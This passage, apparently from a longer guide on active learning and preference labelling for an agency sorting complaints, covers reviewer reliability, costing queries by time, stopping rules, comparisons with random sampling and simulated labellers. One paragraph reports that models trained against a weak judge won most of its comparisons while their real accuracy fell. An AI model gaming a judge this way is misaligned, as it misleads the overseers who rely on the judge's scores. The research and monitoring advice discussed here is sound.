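A predicted 50–50 split between reviewers can mean that the two drafts are equally good, that people want different things, or that the reviewers cannot tell which is better. The last case is the most worrying for AI oversight, because one draft may have a serious fault that only a specialist would notice, such as a confident misquotation of refund law.

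If reviewers differ in β, the reliability coefficient in Ghosal and colleagues' choice model, the information from a comparison becomes β²p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference. The table gives β²p(1 − p) for three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Equal rewards | Rewards that differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly guessing (β = 0.2) | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary (β = 1) | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Specialist (β = 2) | 1.00 | 0.010 |

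When two drafts are nearly tied, one specialist's answer provides as much information as four from ordinary reviewers or a hundred from people who are mostly guessing. When one draft is clearly better, the specialist's answer provides very little information because it is almost certain in advance. The agency should therefore save its specialists for close comparisons between substantially different drafts and let ordinary staff or a language model handle the obvious ones.

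Reliability also varies with the kind of prompt, as Liu and colleagues note. Software that assumes β = 1 everywhere would value a near-tie at 0.25, which is 25 times too high when reviewers are mostly guessing. It would then send reviewers the comparisons they are least able to judge. Before buying more votes on such pairs, the agency should try to make the question easier, for example by attaching the relevant law or by asking separately whether each factual claim is correct. Separate "About equal" and "I can't tell" options would also help it distinguish indifference from difficulty.

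Leaving obvious comparisons to a cheap judge is also risky. When Oh and colleagues trained models against a small, weak judge, the models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points. Selecting near-ties for human review would not catch this kind of failure, because the judge's scores clearly favour one answer. Specialists should therefore also judge some randomly chosen pairs for which the reward model already predicts a clear winner.

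## Pricing queries and deciding when to stop

The agency pays for labellers' time, at a rate that depends on their expertise, but so far it has counted its budget in answers, as if they all cost the same. Each question also uses up some of the labellers' patience, which is harder to price.

### How long an answer takes

Active learning tends to select difficult and ambiguous items, which may take people longer to label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) therefore warns that a method's apparent savings depend on how researchers measure cost, and suggests that actual annotation time is probably the best measure. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) adds that when the budget is experts' time, a faster way of labelling, such as correcting a tentative label, saves time beyond any saved by selecting items.

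Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *dopanim*, timed 20 people as they labelled photographs of animals that are easy to confuse. Images chosen by uncertainty sampling took almost a second longer to label, on average, than random ones. Uncertainty sampling still produced a more accurate classifier for the same number of labels, but the extra time offsets part of that gain. If a random image took five seconds, for example, 1,000 chosen images would take about as long as 1,200 random ones. The classifier learned from the correct labels, so its accuracy doesn't reflect any extra mistakes people made on the chosen images.

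Software has to predict how long a query will take to label if it is to account for that time when selecting queries. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, used a formula fitted to the times of real people correcting part-of-speech tags that software had assigned. Each sentence had a fixed overhead equal to the time needed to read about 19 words, and each correction took as long as reading another 1.7 words. If complaints behave similarly, short ones save less time than their length suggests.

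Settles, Craven and Friedland showed in 2008 that software can learn to predict annotation costs from data, but only roughly. According to Haertel and colleagues, such models explain only about 30% to 40% of the variation in cost. That may be enough to distinguish a two-line complaint from a four-page one, but not to predict how long one person will hesitate.

The agency can also limit the time spent on each query. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic set a separate time limit for each query and interrupt the labeller when the time runs out. This produces more answers but makes them somewhat less accurate. For long complaints, the agency could try showing labellers only the first page.

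### Dividing by time

Suppose labelling a long complaint yields 0.71 bits and takes 60 seconds, while labelling a short one yields 0.30 bits and takes 15 seconds. The short complaint yields more information per minute, at 1.2 bits compared with 0.71. If labellers have a fixed number of hours, the agency should ask about complaints like the short one first, provided they aren't near-duplicates.

Haertel and colleagues study ranking queries by return on investment, which is (benefit − cost)/cost. This equals benefit/cost − 1, so it gives the same ranking as benefit/cost, and benefit and cost can be in different units.

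They also prove when the rule is optimal. Each query can be drawn as a line segment whose width is the time it takes and whose height is its benefit. When the segments are joined into a curve, the area under it is largest if the steepest segments come first. Both orders of the two complaints reach 1.01 bits after 75 seconds, but the average over that time is 0.55 bits if the short complaint goes first and 0.46 if the long one does.

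The proof assumes that costs and benefits are uncorrelated, that neither depends on the order of the queries, that labels are independent, and that the estimates are exact apart from a constant factor. Near-duplicate complaints violate the second assumption, because once one is labelled, labelling the others has almost no benefit.

Poor estimates of benefit cause the most visible problems. In a simulation of part-of-speech labelling, Haertel and colleagues found that dividing least confidence by estimated cost did no better than random selection. The model's estimated chance of labelling a whole sentence correctly was often tiny, so nearly every sentence had a least confidence score close to 1. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on cost, and the method kept selecting short sentences from which the model learned little. Taking the negative logarithm of the same probability spread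 the scores out, and the method then beat random selection.

The agency could run into the same problem. A complaint that takes ten seconds to label and that the classifier is 95% sure about has a least confidence score of 0.05, or 0.30 per minute. One that takes four minutes and scores 0.60 gets only 0.15 per minute, so the software would pick the first complaint, even though its label would be nearly useless.

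### Subtracting the cost

The agency can't decide when to stop by dividing each query's value by its cost, because some query always has the highest ratio. To find out whether a query is worth asking, the agency has to subtract its cost from its value, with both in the same unit.

Suppose a bit is worth $1 and labellers cost $18 an hour. The long complaint then has a net value of 71 − 30 = 41 cents, and the short one 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 cents. Ranking by net value puts the long complaint first, which is right if the agency can ask only one more question and has no other use for the time saved.

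If labellers' time is scarce, a minute costs more than the wage, because they could spend it on another query. At a price of 1.2 bits a minute, the best rate available, the short complaint has a net value of zero and the long one −0.49 bits. Subtracting the price of the time from the information gained then leads to the same choice of query as dividing the information by the time.

Bıyık and colleagues use subtraction to decide when a robot should stop asking a person about their preferences. Each question Q has a cost c(Q), which can include the answering time or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The software looks for the question with the highest value of

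I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q)

where the first term is the information gain about the person's weights ω. It stops if and only if even the best question has a negative value.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. Suppose the best question would provide 0.20 bits and cost 0.25, a net loss of 0.05. Asking ten questions would not recover this loss, because their answers overlap, and on average each provides no more information after the others than it would have provided alone. Each question therefore loses at least 0.05 bits on average, and ten lose at least 0.5. If some question has a positive net value, asking it is better than stopping.

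This argument holds only if the model of how people answer is accurate, a person's mistakes are independent once their weights are known, and costs don't fall as the session goes on. If people get faster with practice, a question that costs too much now might be worth asking later.

The proof has another gap, because it compares stopping only with asking lists of questions fixed in advance. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether someone is left-handed or right-handed. It has a follow-up question for each group, which people in the other group would answer at random. The question about handedness provides 1 bit and costs 1.1, and each follow-up provides 0.5 bits on average and costs 0.6. Each question costs 0.1 more than the information it is expected to provide, so the rule would end the session. But asking about handedness and then choosing the matching follow-up provides 2 bits and costs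 1.7. The rule can therefore stop too early when one answer shows which question to ask next.

The agency also has to decide how many bits a minute of labelling is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set their equivalent of this value using 100 simulated people whose true weights they knew, choosing it so that the software would stop asking questions once learning had levelled off. On another 100 simulated people, the software stopped close to the best point in all four tasks. Their studies with real people used a fixed 30 questions, so they did not test the stopping rule.

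### Asking for more than a label

A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried teaching a classifier which words have positive connotations with questions that have more possible answers. One type of question asks people to pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it. Another asks them to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

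The software needs a model of how people answer such questions. It represents each word as a list of numbers x and the classifier as weights θ, and assumes that a person gives the word a score of

a(x·θ) + b + noise

where a and b are constants. Existing ratings of words and photographs fit this pattern, with average scores rising roughly in a straight line as items get further from the classifier's boundary. With the type of noise they assume, people pick the most positive word according to the choice model from the robot experiments, with a word's average score in place of a movement's reward. The software treats a ranking as a series of such choices, first from the whole list and then from the words that remain.

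A ranking puts four words in one of 24 orders and the dividing mark in one of five places, so it has 120 possible answers and provides up to 6.9 bits. The table gives the number of questions needed to reach 75% accuracy multiplied by the expected time per question.

| Question | Maximum information | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
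| Pick one of four and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the divide | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking words reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking one word from a list is slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore chose the question type and list length that gave the most expected information per second. Picking worked best with lists of three words, and ranking with lists of ten, the longest they considered. Choosing questions this way cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that asked only for labels.

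That saving was calculated from real answering times but simulated answers. The timed lists had two to eight words, so the time for ranking ten words is extrapolated. The 4.4 seconds for a plain label also seems to be extrapolated, since people were timed only on picking and ranking, and 4.4 is the average of the two fitted formulas at a list length of one.

Ranking may also produce more mistakes. Of the 101 participants, 83 passed all five easy check questions for picking, but only 63 passed all five for ranking. The simulated labellers did not become less reliable on more complicated questions, so the real saving from ranking could be smaller.

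These questions would help the agency less if each complaint took a minute to read. Picking the most urgent of four complaints and labelling it gives at most 3 bits, while labelling all four separately gives up to 4 bits for the same amount of reading. Ranking could still be worthwhile, because it gives up to 6.9 bits and labellers would need only a little extra time to put the complaints in order.

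### Tiredness and annoyance

A stream of hard questions can frustrate or tire labellers as well as take up their time. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robots that asked difficult questions frustrated people, and Liao and colleagues found that tiredness during a shift was one of the main causes of minority votes. Neither finding shows how quickly accuracy falls when software selects the questions.

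Some evidence suggests that later queries don't always take longer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared questions that their software selected at the start of learning, after about 200 rounds and after about 1,000. Once they allowed for list length, the stage of learning made no measurable difference to answering time (p = 0.90). Their method avoids neutral words that would make people hesitate, which may explain why they did not see the slowdown that Herde and colleagues found with uncertainty sampling. But each person answered only 50 questions in about 20 minutes, which is too short to reveal the effects of a full day of labelling.

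*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes mood and fatigue in the choice of labeller. Its experiment ran for 1,224 annotations, equivalent to two full days, so that both had time to affect performance. The agency could collect its own evidence by recording when each answer arrives and comparing abstentions and answering times on random complaints early and late in a shift. If answers get faster, falling agreement would suggest rushing and steady agreement would suggest practice.

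Mixing in easy complaints might help people stay attentive, but none of these studies tested it. Even a small effect would be enough. If hard complaints take 60 seconds each, adding a 15-second easy one after every four increases the total time by about 6%. For the contested complaint in the earlier table, reducing the error rate from 25% to 24% would raise the information from 0.151 to 0.164 bits, a gain of about 9%. The easy complaints would therefore be worth the extra time if they prevented one mistake in every hundred hard answers. The agency could use the random complaints it already needs for monitoring, since most are easy.

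### Deciding when to stop with noisy labels

The value of another batch depends on how many items the finished classifier will process. *Hitting the Target* (2021) compares 13 stopping rules using the price of a label, the cost of a mistake and the lifetime of the model. If the agency pays 30 cents an answer, a batch of 50 costs $15. Suppose the batch would reduce the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, and each misfiled complaint costs $2. Over 50,000 complaints, this prevents 50 mistakes and saves $100, so the batch is worth buying. If the classifier will handle only 5,000 complaints, the agency should stop, because the batch would save $10, less than its price.

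An improvement that small is hard to measure. As *Active Learning: Problem Settings and Recent Developments* (2020) notes, campaigns with expensive labels cannot be expected to have separate test data, so they have to rely on signs from the learning process itself. In the comparison of 13 rules, one based on stabilising predictions, which checks whether successive classifiers still give different answers, reliably stopped close to where accuracy levelled off.

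Another sign is how often labellers change the classifier's suggested labels. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin, this correction rate levelled off after the fourth of nine rounds, at about the same point as the accuracy measures. Annotation time per sentence behaved similarly. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so they did not test whether stopping on either sign would have worked.

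Labelling problems can make both signs misleading. If the agency's classifier were perfect and its labellers were wrong 20% of the time, they would still change 20% of its suggestions. A falling correction rate could also mean that tired labellers had begun to accept whatever the software suggested. When the agency kept querying scanned letters and received almost no labels, the classifier's predictions stayed stable, although it still had plenty to learn from other complaints.

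A flat accuracy curve is no safer as a signal to stop. With 200 test complaints and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Testing successive classifiers on the same complaints helps, but small gains remain hard to detect. If a new classifier corrects seven of the old one's mistakes and makes three new ones, accuracy rises by two points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time even if the two classifiers were equally accurate.

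Errors in the test labels also make progress look smaller. On the urgency task, if 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a classifier that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy will appear to improve only from 68% to 74%. A perfect classifier would score only 80%. If the test labels share the labellers' systematic mistakes, the measured accuracy can rise while the true accuracy falls.

Before it stops, the agency should therefore find out why the curve is flat. It could have an expert relabel part of the test set, and use one batch on random complaints and another on second opinions. If the random complaints improve the classifier, the selection method has probably kept choosing unhelpful items. If corrected labels improve it, the agency should spend the rest of its budget on relabelling or clearer instructions. One batch may be too small to show a difference, so a lack of improvement is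 only weak evidence that the classifier has finished learning.

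## Checking whether active selection beat random sampling

To find out whether active learning was worth the trouble, the agency has to try both active learning and random sampling on the same budget and compare the results. An accurate classifier isn't enough evidence, because labelling randomly chosen complaints might have produced one just as good.

### Running a fair comparison

The agency needs a test set that it draws at random before any querying starts and never uses for training. Two labellers should sort each test complaint independently, and a supervisor should settle disagreements. Complaints the active learner queried can't serve as the test set. Uncertainty sampling collects borderline cases, so error rates measured on them are too high, as *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* points out.

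The size of the test set limits how small a difference the agency can detect. If only one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of complaints, the agency would need about 300 test complaints for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, and nearly 2,000 for a two-point difference.

The agency then splits its labelling money equally between active selection and random sampling. Both arms start with the same few dozen labels and train the same type of classifier, and each stops when its money runs out, however many labels it has collected. The agency should mix queries from both arms in the same batches without telling labellers which is which, so that practice, tiredness and differences between people affect both equally. It should also decide beforehand what level of spending and which measure of accuracy to use for the comparison, because one method may lead early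 and the other at the end.

With only one run of active selection and one of random sampling, either could come out ahead by luck. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026), on medical images, runs each method with three random seeds and gives every method the same seeds, data splits and training conditions. Matching removes variation that affects all the methods alike, but three seeds are still few. With three pairs of runs, the average difference between two methods has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.7 times for ten pairs. In a live labelling campaign, each repeat also needs new answers from the labellers, because different starting labels lead to different queries. Retraining on the same labels with a new seed measures only the variation from training.

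Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, object that collecting a large random sample for comparison defeats the purpose of active learning. They add that a lead early in a campaign does not guarantee a lead later. However, the agency can still train its final classifier on the labels from both arms, so it loses only what active selection would have saved on half the budget. It loses less if it had already planned to make half its queries random to limit sampling bias.

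### Counting every paid response

Suppose active selection reaches the target accuracy with 700 labelled complaints and random sampling needs 1,000. The selected complaints are harder, so the agency gets second opinions on 20% of them, compared with 5% of the random ones. Labellers answer 85% of queries about selected complaints and 95% of queries about random ones. They spend 72 seconds on each selected complaint and 60 seconds on each random one, whether they answer or abstain, and earn $18 an hour.

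| What the agency counts | Random sampling | Active selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled complaints | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Answers, including second opinions | 1,050 | 840 | −20% |
| Queries, including abstentions | 1,105 | 988 | −11% |
| Labellers' time | 18.4 hours | 19.8 hours | +7% |
| Cost | $332 | $356 | +7% |

The method that looked 30% more efficient actually costs more. Even a 30% saving would have been only about $100 here, which would not pay for much of a programmer's time to set up the system. The same percentage would be worth far more if the labellers were doctors or the agency needed 100,000 answers.

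Active selection may also need extra labels for testing. With random sampling, the agency can estimate accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the labels and tests on the rest. Cross-validation on actively selected labels gives a biased estimate unless the agency weights them. Buying 200 random labels for testing instead, at 30 cents each, would add $60 to the cost of active selection. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* calls a study "budget-complete" only if it counts the labels needed for both training and validation. The paper reviews 164 studies and reports that evaluations almost never count validation labels and often have no random baseline.

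### Why published savings may not carry over

Lowell and colleagues simulated campaigns on four collections of short texts, with three types of classifier and three selection methods. In 75% of the combinations of classifier, collection and budget, at least one method beat random sampling. But anyone running a real campaign has to choose a method in advance, and individual methods won in only 60.9% of cases. A method that made no difference would win about half the time. The results also depended on seemingly minor details, such as which ready-made word vectors the classifiers used. However, active learning consistently beat random sampling at finding names of people and places in text.

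Later comparisons disagree about which method to use. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, note that three earlier surveys all ranked uncertainty-based methods highest but each recommended a different one, while two other studies found that different kinds of method did better. When researchers repeated one large benchmark, more than half of the methods had no significant advantage over random sampling. Gonsior and colleagues suspected that the experimental settings caused these contradictions, so they tested over 4.6 million combinations, covering 92 datasets and 28 selection methods. They found that even the way a method was programmed had a surprising influence on its results. The agency therefore can't expect the best method in a published comparison to also be the best for its own complaints.

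#### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

Labelled data often outlast the model that selected them. If the agency replaces its classifier in two years, it will probably train the new one on the old labels, which reflect what the old classifier was unsure about.

Lowell and colleagues tested whether data selected by one type of model helps train another. On the task of telling objective sentences from subjective ones, a recurrent neural network reached 87.6% accuracy when trained on data it had selected itself and 86.7% when trained on random data. It reached only 86.3% with data selected by a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier, and 85.8% with data selected by a different neural network. Across the text classification experiments, data selected by another model beat random data in only 37.5% of cases. In the name-finding task, data selected by another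 model still did better than random.

These models were small by current standards. Models that have already learned from large amounts of text may agree more about which items are useful, but the agency shouldn't rely on that. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) proposes a remedy: train an intermediate model on the selected labels, use it to label more of the pool, and filter those extra labels before using them to help train the new model. If the intermediate model is much weaker than the new one and the filter is too lenient, training directly on the selected labels can work better. Labelling randomly chosen items is a simpler safeguard, because the choice doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses.

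### Whether language models have reduced the need

A language model can sort complaints from written instructions alone, so the agency may not need to train a classifier on human labels. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. Most had lacked labelled data before, and 94% of those respondents agreed that the shortage remains a limiting factor. About 80% thought many problems would still require training on labelled examples, and only 30% thought artificially generated training data would work for their own tasks.

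The survey also covered 33 active learning projects with human labellers since 2020. Respondents rated 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% said that active learning had been effective, and 28 of the 33 would use it again. Common complaints were unsuitable tools, the effort of setting up active learning and poor performance. These figures probably overstate how well active learning works, because the researchers had emailed 601 people who had published on the subject. The ratings also don't measure how well random sampling would have done on the same projects.

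The survey closed in January 2025, and only two of the 33 projects had used a language model with a billion parameters or more. Models have improved a lot since, so the answers are a poor guide to how many labels people need now. Two other papers show how the roles of language models in active learning are changing. *LAUD* (2025) used active learning to collect labels for tuning language models, which then sorted product names better than models given only instructions or a few examples. This shows that labels helped, but not necessarily that selecting them did. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) puts a language model inside the active learning loop, so that a smaller classifier learns without any human labels. Selection can still save money here by reducing the number of calls to the language model.

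The agency should therefore add a third arm, in which a current language model sorts the test complaints by following the written instructions. If it does as well as the trained classifiers, human labels are more useful for testing it and for settling complaints that the instructions don't cover than for training a classifier. The agency still has to check the model's labels, because Romberg and colleagues cite research in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases.

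### What simulated labellers leave out

Researchers usually test selection methods with simulated labellers, because paying people to answer each method's queries would be expensive. Each type of simulation makes certain methods look better than they would with people.

The simplest simulation looks up the stored label, so every answer is correct, immediate and costs the same. This favours uncertainty sampling, which is not penalised for choosing hard items, and makes second opinions look worthless. Another simulation flips a fixed share of the labels at random. Hard items are then mislabelled no more often than easy ones, so queries near the decision boundary still look safer than they are. Voting also looks too effective, because the simulated labellers make their mistakes independently.

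Some researchers use trained classifiers as labellers. Like people, these make more mistakes on some items than on others, but they can also repeat the active learner's mistakes, as they probably did in the test by Totakura and colleagues. Other researchers divide the items into clusters and make each labeller an expert on one of them. This gives an unrealistic advantage to methods that match labellers to items by region, because real expertise is seldom divided so clearly.

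A formula can also make errors more common on items the classifier is unsure about. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* tried two such formulas. On a small dataset of radar signals, random items with randomly chosen labellers scored 0.907 under the first formula and 0.099 under the second, while OLAS, the paper's own method, scored 0.916 and 0.913. The size of OLAS's advantage therefore depended almost entirely on the formula. With randomly assigned labellers, entropy sampling did worse than random sampling on four of five datasets under the first formula, but better on the partly real crowd labels. On those crowd labels, OLAS did not significantly outperform random items with matched workers (p = 0.11).

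#### Simulated teachers for reward models

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of simulated teachers for testing reward learning. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot, and the researchers know the true reward at every step. The perfect teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and each of the other teachers differs from it in one way.

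| Teacher | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random | People make more mistakes on close comparisons |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model | Mistakes that people share or that don't fit the model |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward | People also skip comparisons that are hard to judge |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close enough | People misjudge how close two clips are |
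| Myopic | Counts later steps more than earlier ones | People's attention varies from clip to clip |

For the myopic teacher, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, so a step ten before the last counts about 35% as much as the last.

The mistake teacher is as reliable on near-ties as on obvious comparisons, which favours methods that select near-ties. The stochastic teacher makes more mistakes on near-ties, but it favours reward models that assume the same formula it uses to generate labels. The skip teacher skips a query only when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, so it doesn't penalise methods for asking hard questions. All the teachers also judge by one fixed reward function, so none represents people who want different things.

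Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms learned fairly well from the skip and equal teachers but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic ones. Selecting uncertain comparisons gave better results than choosing at random on a task with a four-legged robot, but spreading queries out did not. The uncertain comparisons produced more ties, yet the reward model learned more from them. A real reviewer might have guessed on those pairs instead of recognising them as ties.

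Lee and colleagues changed one teacher behaviour at a time to isolate its effect, but they note that their software can combine several. Before choosing a method, the agency could simulate a teacher that errs, skips and declares ties about as often as its own staff do on each kind of comparison. A method that beats random sampling only with a perfect teacher would be a poor choice.

### Finding out why a campaign failed

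If active selection did no better than random sampling, the agency can look for the cause by comparing selected complaints with random ones. For each group, it needs to estimate the error rate by having an expert check a sample of answers, calculate the abstention rate from its records, and measure agreement using second opinions.

| Selected complaints compared with random ones | Likely cause | What to change |
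|---|---|---|
| More errors and less agreement | Ambiguous complaints, or labellers without the necessary knowledge | Clarify the instructions, send hard complaints to better labellers, or use a score that allows for errors |
| More errors but equal agreement | A misunderstanding that labellers share | Get an expert's corrections and rewrite the instructions, since more votes won't help |
| More abstentions | Missing information, or labellers who avoid hard complaints | Multiply scores by the response probability, or change how labellers are paid |
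| No difference on any measure | Near-duplicates, complaints the model can't learn from, or a neglected part of the pool | Spread queries out, make more of them random, or try another classifier |
| Many errors in both groups | Poor labelling in general | Fix the training or instructions before changing the selection method |

Small samples will show only large differences. Telling a 25% error rate from a 20% one would take over 1,000 complaints in each group. Realistic gaps may be that small. In the data from Totakura and colleagues, the share of queries that returned a correct label was five to seven percentage points lower for entropy sampling than for random sampling.

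Selection may have failed for more than one reason, and a higher error rate doesn't prove that errors were the cause. The agency should change one thing, then run another small pair of arms to see whether the accuracy gap changes.
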